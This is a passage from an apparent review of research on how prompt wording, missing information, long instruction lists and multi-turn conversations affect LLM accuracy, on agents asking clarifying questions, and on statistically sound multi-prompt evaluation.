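On the voting messages, reasoning made the minimal prompt 11.5 points worse. The model may have worked out its own meaning for levels 0 to 3 and then applied it carefully, which would produce more errors than a rough guess. With the full text, reasoning added almost nothing on either strategic task.

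Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that reasoning can't make up for an underspecified prompt, but this conclusion fits the results for the voting messages much better than those for the other two tasks. Reasoning recovered nearly two-thirds of the gain from the full text on the coordination messages, and it helped considerably more than the full text did on promises.

A fuller prompt can also reduce accuracy. On promises, with reasoning on, adding the codebook's text lowered GPT 5.4's accuracy from 82.7% to 73.0%. Perhaps the model applied the written rules more literally than the annotators had, though the experiment doesn't test this. With the full text, the other three models started out less accurate but gained 6.5 to 9.4 points on promises when reasoning was turned on.

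Reasoning is more useful when the question itself is hard. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the entrance exam for US law schools. Turning reasoning off lowered accuracy by up to 8 points in the two models that allowed it, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Changing the prompt hardly mattered. A minimal prompt said only that this was an LSAT question and asked for the answer. Another gave the model an expert role and a method for eliminating wrong choices, and a third demanded a single letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% on 1,037 questions with all three prompts.

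Scores that close to 100% have little room to vary. But two small models, trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, scored only about 57% and 63%, and their averages also moved by no more than 1.5 points. Their accuracy estimates were noisier, however, so Ku could not show that their results were equivalent to within two points. An exam question with five printed choices already specifies the task, so even the minimal prompt left out little. The study shows that reasoning models can be stable under a complete prompt, but it didn't test incomplete ones.

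Telling a model how to reason can also make its results more sensitive to a prompt's wording. *PILAPS* (2026), a benchmark of implied meaning in English and Chinese, tested eight models with three wordings of each prompt. Wording had no overall effect on accuracy, but results varied more with wording when prompts prescribed a reasoning strategy than when they were plain.

### Which models gain most from detail?

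Çelebi and Penczynski write in their introduction that the full codebook does not significantly help smaller models and can even hurt them. Their results for strategic reasoning contradict this, since both small models gained at least 15 points from the full text. The claim does fit their results for background material. With the full classification instructions for the voting messages, the small models did best when given little or no description of the experiment and the theory.

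Large models can also do worse when the prompt contains more text. The larger Qwen model lost about 4 points on promises when it received the codebook's full text. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.685 on the protest reports when the prompt contained ten similar labeled reports, and 0.639 when it also contained the codebook. The examples had apparently already given the model most of the information it could use.

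The same instruction can have opposite effects on two sizes of one model. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) gave image-reading models cognitive tasks designed for children. On visual pattern puzzles, an expert system prompt raised accuracy by 12.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL and lowered it by 20.3 points for the 2-billion-parameter version.

*DETAIL Matters* (Kim, 2025) reports that the weaker of two models gained more from detailed prompts, the reverse of what Çelebi and Penczynski found for strategic reasoning. Accuracy rose from 60% with vague prompts to 83% with detailed ones for GPT-4, and from 34% to 68% for o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. But the study has only 30 tasks, six in each of five categories, which is too few to settle the disagreement. GPT-4's improvement amounts to about seven tasks.

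Kim's method for making the vague prompts is a bigger problem. GPT-4 wrote the tasks and their answers, then rewrote each prompt with instructions to keep the core question but "remove guidance and constraints". Nobody checked the results by hand. If a rewrite removed a number from a word problem, the original answer was no longer the only correct one, and no model could be expected to find it. Mathematics gained the most from detail, 47 points, which is what such deletions would produce. GPT-3.5 judged the answers, and Kim acknowledges that the study did not validate these judgments and that the differences are only directional.

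### Reworded clinical cases

Several medical studies from 2026 seem to contradict the finding that a complete prompt makes wording unimportant. The most careful is *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* by Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026). They reworded 200 multiple-choice medical questions in up to ten ways, for instance by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. They then removed rewordings that changed the meaning, using three models trained to detect whether one text implies another, followed by two LLM judges and a clinician, which left 1,761 versions.

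Depending on the model and dataset, 7% to 17% of the rewordings changed the answer. For 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right. The prompt included an instruction to choose one option from A to E, listed all five options, and ended in "Answer:", so a missing task description or label list can't explain the changes. This is good evidence that underspecified templates aren't the only cause of sensitivity.

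The study by Alkaeed and colleagues is not good evidence about large models, because all 16 models tested had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They also ran the models in a compressed form that stores each parameter in only four bits, which added some of the instability. LLaMA-3.1-8B changed its answer for 7% of the rewordings on one dataset when compressed and for 3% at normal precision. Finally, they scored answers by label probability, which Hua and colleagues found can vary much more than the answers a model writes out.

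The study also reworded the case and left the template unchanged. A codebook can specify exactly how to classify a case without helping a model recognise that two descriptions of a symptom mean the same thing. Çelebi and Penczynski found robustness to changes in the instructions around a message, so the two results would be compatible even if the models were the same size.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) uses much stronger language, calling the unpredictability of medical models unacceptable, but its evidence is weaker. The study tested older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 questions. For GPT-3.5, the share of valid responses fell from 99% to 96% when medical terms were replaced and to 94% when sentences were restructured. Valid responses are not necessarily correct, although the paper's conclusion treats similar figures as accuracy. Some rewordings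 may also have changed the meaning. One of the paper's examples replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it.

Narrow training can produce sensitivity that has little to do with the prompt. *RetiJev* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to grade eye disease from notes in a standard wording. Its accuracy was 99.6% on new notes in that wording and 78.1% on notes that an unfamiliar model had paraphrased. The accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter model without this training fell only from 87.2% to 83.3%. Adding one paraphrase of each training case raised the small model's accuracy on the unfamiliar paraphrases to 97.4%, so its sensitivity evidently came from the lack of variety in its training text.

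### Stable averages and changing answers

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Çelebi and Penczynski tested whether average accuracy changed, while the clinical studies often counted changed answers. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) measured both in four systems that answer questions about pathology images. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on accuracy, yet it changed between 8% and 23% of the answers. Such changes might be tolerable when estimating how common a diagnosis is, but not when diagnosing an individual patient.

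As with LLM judges, counts of changed answers need a baseline from repeats of the same prompt. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested an added instruction meant to stop models from answering clinical questions overconfidently when there is too little evidence. When the researchers repeated the test five times with random sampling, only 68% of individual results were the same every time.

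The average effect of the instruction was much steadier. On a subset of 80 questions, the original wording reduced unsafe overconfidence by 29.4 points, and two paraphrases reduced it by 29.4 and 28.1 points. The two models in this check, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are newer than the ones Çelebi and Penczynski tested, but adding the instruction again had a large effect and rewording it had almost none.

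Averages were also stable in other recent tests. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models paraphrases of 262 dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first, and found no reliable shift in how often the models put the living creature first. Two judges had to approve every paraphrase, so changes in meaning are less likely to have affected the comparison.

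Deliberately difficult rewordings still cause errors in fairly recent models. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to find paraphrases that make other models answer factual questions inconsistently. These paraphrases worked on GPT-5, although stronger models generally made fewer errors. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested paraphrases of the 500 medical image questions that had produced the most changed answers across models. Paraphrasing changed 19.3% of GPT-5-mini's answers and 22.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, but because of how the questions were chosen, these figures don't estimate how often answers change on ordinary questions.

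### Missing information in the newest models

Tests on models from the summer of 2026 show that leaving out information still hurts performance far more than these changes of wording. Huang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. When the goal was ambiguous or missing, the share of completed tasks fell by 57 percentage points. Unclear context stopped the agents less often but made them use more tokens, probably because they had to search through and compare possible sources.

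When the prompt obscured or omitted a restriction, the agents completed almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that complied with all the restrictions fell by 73 points. These violations show that a capable model can finish a task and give no sign that its instructions were incomplete. Many of them don't show poor judgment, because the agent had never seen the rule it broke.

Some of the unfinished tasks also reflect reasonable behaviour, because an agent that stopped to ask what the user wanted received no reply and its run counted as incomplete. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) found that complete prompts beat underspecified ones by 10.9 to 95.3 points in mathematics, medical questions and coding, and that models were poor at identifying what was missing or declining to answer. A larger model can't recover a necessary number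 that the prompt leaves out, so the best it can do is ask for it.

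## What happens when the task is open-ended and cannot be fully specified?

When a task is open-ended, a model has to decide whatever the prompt leaves out. It often makes the choice the writer wanted, but less consistently than when the prompt states the requirement. Yang and colleagues found that models met requirements 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the prompt omitted them. Models also follow each requirement less reliably as the list grows, so listing every one doesn't solve the problem. A model can ask about missing details, but the agents tested in early 2026 often guessed instead.

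### Requirements left unstated

No prompt for a travel assistant can cover everything a traveller might need to know, whereas a prompt for classifying film reviews can easily list the two permitted labels. Yang and colleagues studied three open-ended tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. They compiled 20 requirements for each, such as warning about the weather or opening with a summary. GPT-4o generated candidate requirements from published prompts, possible failures and the output of smaller models, and the researchers kept those that at least one of three human annotators considered important. A short program or an LLM judge then checked every output against every requirement. On a sample, the LLM judges agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

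Each prompt in the main experiment stated ten of a task's 20 requirements. The first prompt stated requirements 1 to 10, the second stated 2 to 11, and so on, wrapping back to 1 after 20. Each requirement therefore appeared in ten prompts and was missing from the other ten.

The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an omitted requirement in at least 98% of its outputs. This share was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations, as a visa reminder applies only to trips abroad. In the most extreme case, leaving out a requirement lowered compliance by 93.1 points. Developers also seem to specify many things that models do anyway. Models almost always met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts without seeing them.

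Compliance with omitted requirements had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across prompts, more than twice that for stated requirements. When Yang and colleagues controlled for conflicts between requirements, the standard deviation was 7.9 points for omitted requirements and 0.8 for stated ones. Compliance near 100% has little room to vary, but that probably doesn't explain all of the tenfold difference.

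This is some of the best evidence that missing information makes a model's behaviour unstable, because the rest of the prompt changed in the same way for stated and omitted requirements. But the prompts differed in content as well as wording, so the result doesn't measure how sensitive models are to surface variation.

Compliance with omitted requirements was also less stable when the model changed. The researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama-3-70B. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of omitted requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim. A developer who had tested only the older version would have had little reason to ask for skimmable text in the prompt.

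### The cost of long lists of instructions

Listing every requirement in the prompt only partly fixes underspecification, because models follow requirements less reliably when there are many. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt, but with 19 requirements, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama.

These averages make long prompts look more reliable than they are for a developer who needs every requirement met at once. If compliance with each requirement were independent of the others, the chance of meeting all 19 would be

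$$0.987^{19} \approx 78\%, \qquad 0.850^{19} \approx 5\%, \qquad 0.797^{19} \approx 1\%$$

for the single-requirement rate, GPT-4o and Llama respectively. Real failures tend to cluster in certain outputs and certain requirements, so these are only rough estimates. In one case, GPT-4o's compliance with an instruction to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points, although Yang and colleagues saw no obvious conflict with the rest of the prompt.

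Some requirements conflict, which could account for part of the decline. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) avoids this problem by combining up to ten writing instructions, or six coding instructions, that one answer can satisfy, and it checks each one with a program. Kutomanov (2026) recounts in *Instruction Capacity* that the share of answers meeting all the instructions still fell steadily as their number grew. With ten instructions, this share was 0.657 when an LLM judge scored the answers but only 0.213 when the program did. A lenient judge can therefore hide much of the drop in compliance that comes with a long prompt.

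Kutomanov measured this loss of accuracy with very simple instructions, each telling GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could follow about 37 or 38 of these rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when the text was full of words to replace. GPT-4o, a larger model, fell to 85% with 19 of the travel, code and product requirements. How well a model follows instructions evidently depends on their difficulty and how often each one applies, as well as on their number.

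The number of rules in a prompt seems to matter more than how they are presented. In a study by Eliav that Kutomanov describes, five models received between 10 and 160 rules in different formats and positions. By 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one, regardless of format or position. Placement had some effect with shorter lists, but the direction varied by model.

Adding an instruction raises total compliance only if the new requirement gains more than the others lose. Llama's compliance fell by 19 points as the number of requirements rose from one to 19, or about 1.06 points for each addition. If the decline is steady, adding the nineteenth requirement lowers compliance with the other 18 by roughly 19 points combined. Stating a requirement raised compliance with it by 22.6 points on average, so these losses would cancel most of the typical gain. A requirement that the model already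 meets 98% of the time can gain at most 2 points, so stating it would do more harm than good.

### Choosing which requirements to state

Yang and colleagues built an optimizer that searches for the best subset to state. For each requirement *i*, let $r_i$ be 1 if the prompt states it and 0 if not. The optimizer looks for

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \{0,1\}^n} f(r)$$

where *f* is average compliance with all the requirements, including the unstated ones. With 20 requirements there are more than a million subsets, so the optimizer uses a method called the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator. It divides the subsets tried so far into those that scored well and the rest. It then estimates how often each requirement appears in the two groups and tries a new subset that resembles the better group.

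The researchers applied this to Llama's prompts with 19 requirements and let it try nine prompts. They also gave COPRO, an existing prompt-rewriting program, feedback on each requirement and called this version COPRO-R. The table shows average compliance, with prompt length in tokens in brackets.

| Task | Original | Chosen subset | COPRO-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code explanation | 75.4% (342) | 77.3% (187) | 84.2% (337) |
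| Travel advice | 80.3% (299) | 81.0% (170) | 81.1% (281) |
| Product descriptions | 83.5% (303) | 92.2% (147) | 91.3% (220) |

Choosing a subset raised compliance by 3.8 points on average, and COPRO-R raised it by 5.8. On travel advice, both gained less than a point, too little to show a real improvement. The optimizer's clearest benefit was a prompt about half as long that did at least as well as the original.

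It is less clear how much of the gain came from choosing the right requirements. The optimizer dropped 52.8% of them, about as many as if it had tossed a coin for each, and shortening the list helps regardless of which ones are removed. Comparing its choices with random subsets of the same size would separate the effect of selection from the effect of a shorter list. The choices probably weren't random, though, because the optimizer dropped 77.0% of the format requirements, which models often meet without being told to.

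The formula also gives every requirement equal weight. Suggesting a dangerous activity counts the same as omitting a summary, so the optimizer might drop a safety rule to improve compliance with two minor ones. A developer could prevent this by giving important requirements more weight or by always keeping them in the prompt.

### Does more detail produce better code?

Programming is a useful case to study because tests can check whether code works, however the model writes it. *More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) introduced *PartialOrderEval*, a framework that gives each programming problem 41 prompts ordered by detail. The least detailed prompt contains only the function's signature (its name and inputs) and any code it depends on. The most detailed prompt describes the function step by step. The other 39 either summarize the most detailed prompt in 10 to 200 words or omit some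 of its paragraphs or sentences.

The gains were largest on ParEval-OpenMP, a set of 60 problems in parallel programming, where a program divides its work among several processors. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 48.3% of them with the barest prompts, 66.7% with the original prompts, 80.0% with 200-word summaries and 96.7% with the fullest prompts. On HumanEval, a set of easier Python problems, the model solved about 86% with either the original or the fullest prompts. It solved 92.1% with the 200-word summaries, so the fullest prompts may have contained distracting detail.

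This doesn't show that the original ParEval prompts were underspecified. GPT-4.1 wrote the fullest prompts from working solutions, and Zi and colleagues then tested them on the same Qwen model, editing or regenerating any prompt on which it scored below 80%. They revised 19 of the 60 ParEval-OpenMP prompts this way. If the model had scored zero on those 19 and passed the rest, the first drafts would have scored 41 out of 60, or 68.3%, barely above the original 66.7%. Most of the reported gain may therefore come from revising the prompts until this model succeeded.

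The same calculation for the serial problems, which don't involve parallel processing, gives 54 out of 60, or 90%, compared with 80% for the original prompts. The extra detail probably helped on these problems before any revision. The Llama models also improved with more detail, even though the researchers hadn't revised the prompts for those models.

Zi and colleagues' experiment can't separate the benefit of a more complete specification from the benefit of implementation steps. Longer prompts more often described inputs, outputs and edge cases, but they also more often included steps for writing the code. One original prompt tells the model to compute the running totals of a list and includes a worked example, so a programmer would know exactly what the function should do. The 25-word summary drops the example and explains how to divide the list into chunks, add up each chunk and combine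 the results, which gives the model part of the solution rather than a more complete specification.

### Incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory descriptions

*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) instead started with clear programming problems and introduced flaws into their descriptions. GPT-4 rewrote each problem from HumanEval and MBPP, another set of Python problems, to make it incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. Five researchers reviewed the rewritten problems and judged that 93% had the intended flaw and 85% sounded natural. The team corrected the others by hand. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems that four of the seven models solved on their first attempt.

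| Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 37.8 | 25.0 | 24.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.3 | 56.1 | 54.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.0 | 61.1 | 56.1 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4 | 73.8 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 6.7 |

Larbi and colleagues summarise the losses as 20 to 40 points, but contradictions lowered the HumanEval scores of six of the seven models by more than 40 points. Larger models didn't necessarily do better when the description was incomplete. Qwen's 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions both kept 71% of their original score.

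Calling these results a lack of robustness is only partly fair, because the researchers scored every program with the original tests, which accept only the original meaning. One problem was to compute the volume of a triangular prism. When the description no longer included the word "triangular", the model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input. That is a sensible approach for a prism, but it fails tests that supply the triangle's measurements. When a description is contradictory, no program can meet every demand, so a low score mostly shows that the program didn't meet the particular demand that the tests check.

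More worryingly, the models rarely gave any sign of a problem. With incomplete descriptions, 98% of GPT-4's HumanEval programs ran without errors, the same as with the original descriptions, but more than half gave wrong results. In a separate test, models had to tell 300 flawed descriptions from 300 clear ones. The best model scored 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and some did no better than chance.

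### When details arrive over several turns

In conversation, people often start with a vague request and add details later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces called shards. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. The first shard asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later shards add his speed, the target and finally the melting. Before the last shard, the natural answer is three hours, but the melting cuts Jay's gain to 12 snowballs an hour, so the correct answer is five hours.

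The experiment covered 15 models and six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems. GPT-4o mini simulated the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. As a control, the models also received all the shards together as a bulleted list, which keeps the new wording but reveals everything at once.

With the bulleted list, models averaged 95.1% of their performance with the original instruction, so rewording did little harm. When the pieces of the instruction arrived one at a time in conversation, performance fell by an average of 39% relative to the original. GPT-4.1, for example, solved 93.0% of the database problems with the original instruction, 86.5% with the list and 46.0% in conversation. It had all the information by the last turn, so its failures can't be due to an incomplete final prompt.

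Laban and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to models answering before they know enough. The models fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on their early answers when new details arrive. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better. They wrote longer replies, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

To separate ability from consistency, the researchers ran each conversation ten times. They define aptitude *A* as the 90th percentile of the scores and unreliability *U* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

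$$A = P_{90}, \qquad U = P_{90} - P_{10}$$

Aptitude fell by about 15%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The researchers conclude that the models mostly lost reliability, but the measures exaggerate this contrast on the four of six tasks where answers are scored only as right or wrong. Under the usual way of computing percentiles, two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100. A model that falls from ten successes to two therefore loses no aptitude, although most users would say it had become much worse at the task.

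The simulated conversations are also artificial, since real users rarely reveal exactly one fact per turn. But when Laban and colleagues split instructions into just two parts, GPT-4o's unreliability still rose from 19 to 49 points. Telling models that a conversation might be underspecified improved performance by only about 1%. Repeating all earlier details at every turn helped more, but models still performed worse than when given a complete instruction.

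Training can remove much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to wait until the final turn to answer, and then to respond as it would have if given the complete instruction at once. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in sharded conversations rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The only guide to the right answers was the model's own single-turn behaviour, so the improvement suggests that it could already solve many of these problems and failed mainly because it answered too soon.

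### Guessing or asking

A model that notices a gap can guess or ask. Let *g* be the probability that its guess is right, *L* the cost of a wrong guess, *c* the cost of asking, and *a* the probability that asking produces a useful answer. If an unhelpful reply leaves the model where it started, asking is worthwhile when

$$a\,(1-g)\,L > c$$

Suppose a wrong guess leads to an hour of rework, a question takes three minutes of the user's time, and nine in ten questions get a useful answer. If the model's guess is right 98% of the time, asking saves about one minute of rework on average, less than the question takes. If the guess is right half the time, asking saves 27 minutes of rework on average. An assistant that asked about every omission would waste time on the many requirements that models meet by default.

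*LHAW* tests which omissions matter by removing information from tasks and then running agents on them. An omission is benign if the agents reliably succeed anyway, divergent if their results vary, and outcome-critical if they always fail. On one set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 60.5% with one piece of information missing and 38.7% with two. Access to a simulated user raised these figures to 73.7% and 80.6%. The benchmark includes only tasks that certain models, including Opus 4.5, had completed with full information, which may somewhat exaggerate the drop from its 100% baseline.

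Replacing a detail in a prompt with a vague phrase, such as "the file", could cause more trouble than deleting it. Agents often confidently assumed the wrong meaning for the phrase, whereas a deletion could make the gap easier to notice.

*Ambig-SWE* tested agents on 500 software bugs whose reports GPT-4o had shortened. When the prompt required agents to question a simulated user, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of its rate with the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B's was 54%. These figures may slightly overstate the benefit of asking questions, because the simulated user could also tell agents which files needed changes, and the full reports didn't always include that information.

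Without that requirement, whether an agent asked questions depended heavily on the prompt's wording, and the same instruction could make one model ask more and another ask less. When told neutrally that it could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask any for 44% of the shortened reports. That fell to 18% when the prompt said questions were critical to success. The same change raised DeepSeek-v2's failure rate from 31% to 94%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions.

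Newer models also differ widely in how often they ask questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions on underspecified office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. A high rate isn't necessarily good, because the best rate depends on how many of the gaps an agent could have filled without asking.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) designed 300 tasks on which guessing almost never works. Each task has three to five gaps or contradictions that an agent typically discovers only while working. For instance, one database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts.

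| Model | Database, full information | Database, may ask | Software, full information | Software, may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The falls are large partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. Claude resolved 61.2% of the gaps in the database tasks. At an average of 3.8 gaps per task, it would resolve all of them in only about 15% of attempts if its success on each gap were independent of the others. The researchers also rejected tasks that agents could solve by guessing. The results show that these models were poor at finding and asking about critical gaps, but not how often such gaps arise in ordinary work.

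To discourage agents from asking about everything, Trinh and colleagues combine the share of useful questions (precision) with the share of gaps resolved (recall):

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions, only four of them useful, and resolves four of five gaps scores 14.5%. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to improve this score also raised the share of tasks it completed, and the benefit carried over between database and software tasks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) supports limiting the number of questions, reporting that performance on software tasks often levels off or declines as agents ask more.

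Answering clarifying questions may not fully make up for an incomplete prompt. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), models received an ambiguous programming request followed by the right questions and their answers. The models did better than with the ambiguous request alone, but slightly worse than with the complete requirement. Laban and colleagues similarly found that models handle information less well when it is spread over a conversation. They recommend gathering the details into one instruction and starting a new conversation with it.

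Clarifying questions are also less useful when a developer writes one prompt for thousands of users. A traveller can tell an assistant where they are going, but not whether its developer wants every reply to mention visas. The developer has to decide that beforehand, then either state the requirement in the prompt or check that the model meets it without being told, and repeat the check whenever the prompt or the model changes.

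## How should capability be measured when scores depend on the prompt?

To find out what a model can do, an evaluator should state the task, the permitted answers and the format, try several equivalent templates, and report how much the scores vary. This measures what the model can do when the task is clear. Evaluators need separate tests to find out how well it handles the prompts people actually write and how badly it does with an unlucky one. The choice of prompts can also change which of two models looks better, as it did for film reviews in the study by Pecher and colleagues.

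### What the score is for

France's national institute for AI evaluation advises evaluators to settle first which decision a result will inform and what result would change that decision, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The right prompts to test depend on that decision.

| Quantity | Prompts to test | A decision it serves |
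|---|---|---|
| Clear-task performance | Complete prompts, adapted to each model if necessary | Whether a model could help with something dangerous |
| Everyday performance | A sample of what users really write | Which model to put into a product for the public |
| Worst-case performance | Many wordings, including bad ones | Whether to let a model act where a single failure is costly |

In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) estimate a model's accuracy under many prompt templates. They take the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, the median as typical performance, and the 5th percentile as the low end for someone unfamiliar with prompting. These interpretations hold only if the templates resemble what those people would write. The MMLU templates differed in features such as dashes and colons, whereas an inexperienced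 user is more likely to leave out something important, so the 5th percentile will probably overestimate the accuracy such users get. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose the set of prompts remains an open question.

A low score on an unclear prompt is weak evidence that a model can't do a task, because able models fail such prompts too. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't do something. A model that can't do it fails the test 95% of the time with any prompt, and a model that can do it fails with probability *f*. After a failure, Bayes' rule gives

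$$p(\text{unable} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.95}{0.95 + f}$$

If a model that has the ability fails 10% of the time with a clear prompt, a failure raises the probability that the model lacks the ability from 50% to 90%. If it fails 70% of the time with an unclear prompt, a failure raises that probability only to 58%. A pass with the unclear prompt is stronger evidence than a failure. An able model would pass 30% of the time and an unable one 5% of the time, so a pass makes it 86% likely that the model has the ability.

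### Which film-review model is better?

Pecher and colleagues' results for two base models on SST2, with label-probability scoring and standard deviations in brackets, give opposite rankings.

| Base model | Minimal templates | Instruction templates |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 82.6 (5.06) | 77.59 (11.89) |
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 69.21 (7.25) | 85.37 (4.28) |

The smaller model scores 13.4 points higher than the larger model with minimal templates and 7.8 points lower with instruction templates. If we treat the templates as independent draws, the standard errors of these gaps are about 3.0 and 4.2 points, so the smaller model's lead is unlikely to be chance, but the larger model's lead could be.

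Much of the larger model's lead comes from the three instruction templates that worked badly with LLaMA-3.2. With each model's best group of templates, LLaMA-3.2 scores 85.45% (minimal templates) and LLaMA-3.1 scores 86.96% (instructions). Choosing the groups after seeing the accuracies inflates both scores a little, but the models seem about equally good at judging film reviews when the prompt suits them.

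Both rankings in the table are valid. An evaluator who had to use a base model with a bare cue would be right to pick the smaller one. But publishing the minimal-template scores as a measure of ability would be a mistake, since they make the larger model look much worse at a task it can do.

### A procedure

The steps below measure clear-task performance, and also how much of it depends on the information in the prompt.

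1. Decide what counts as a correct answer, then write an instruction that states the task, the permitted answers and the answer format.
2. Write about ten templates with this same information in different wordings and layouts, before seeing any scores.
3. Run all of them on the same test items with the same scorer. Read a sample of the outputs, especially those in which the scorer found no answer. With label-probability scoring, look at the label mass as well.
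4. Remove one piece of information, such as the list of labels, from all ten templates and run them again. Repeat for the other pieces and for important combinations.
5. Report the mean, the standard deviation and the spread over the complete templates, and report separately how much each removal cost.

Step 4 keeps evaluators from mistaking a missing instruction for sensitivity to wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by Solomon Messing, gives an example in a footnote. Messing ran MMLU questions with four equivalent prompts, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. Differences between prompts accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated average accuracy. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses reached the length limit before giving an answer. Counting those as wrong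 would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

Messing was right to exclude the fifth prompt when measuring sensitivity to wording, because the outputs show that the models reached the length limit on that prompt. Pooling all five prompts would have made the models look very sensitive to wording. The fifth prompt is still useful for showing what happens when someone forgets to state the format.

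Missing answers should also have their own column in the results. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, an account of AISI's early work, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen often distinguish the share of correct answers among all questions from the share among questions the model attempted. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 10 wrong, and gives no usable answer to 30, the two figures are 60% and 86%. The higher figure could overstate the model's ability if the model skipped the hardest questions. With a gap this large, the evaluator should look at those 30 cases before drawing any conclusion.

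Low label mass is a similar warning, and no more than that, as the AG News results showed.

### How many templates are enough?

A larger test set doesn't remove the error from relying on one template. Leaving out several smaller terms, Messing's formula for the variance of an estimated accuracy is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}$$

where *N* is the number of test items, *V* the number of templates, and the two σ² are the variances between items and between templates.

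If a model is right 80% of the time, the variance between items is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If its accuracy also has a standard deviation of 5 points across templates, the standard error with 1,000 items and one template is 5.2 points. An evaluator who ignored the variation between templates would report 1.3. Using 10,000 items with one template lowers the actual standard error only to 5.0, while spreading the same 1,000 items over ten templates, with 100 items each, lowers it to 2.0.

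Messing found the same problem in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. When an LLM judge replaced the voters, intervals based on one judge and one prompt should have contained the average over all judges and prompts 95% of the time. With 2,000 matches, they did so only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result of that one setup.

Splitting the items among templates gives a good average but a poor estimate for each template, since each one sees only a few items. PromptEval, the method of Maia Polo and colleagues, fills in the missing results. In its simplest form, it gives every template *i* a level of effectiveness $\theta_i$ and every item *j* a difficulty $\beta_j$, and assumes that

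$$p(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

The evaluator runs a small, balanced sample of template–item pairs and fits the formula to the results. A template's estimated accuracy combines its results on the tested items with predictions for the rest. If a template got 16 of 20 items right and the formula predicts 70% on the other 80, the estimate is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 70% = 72%. More elaborate versions also use each template's features, so results for one template help predict the accuracy of similar ones.

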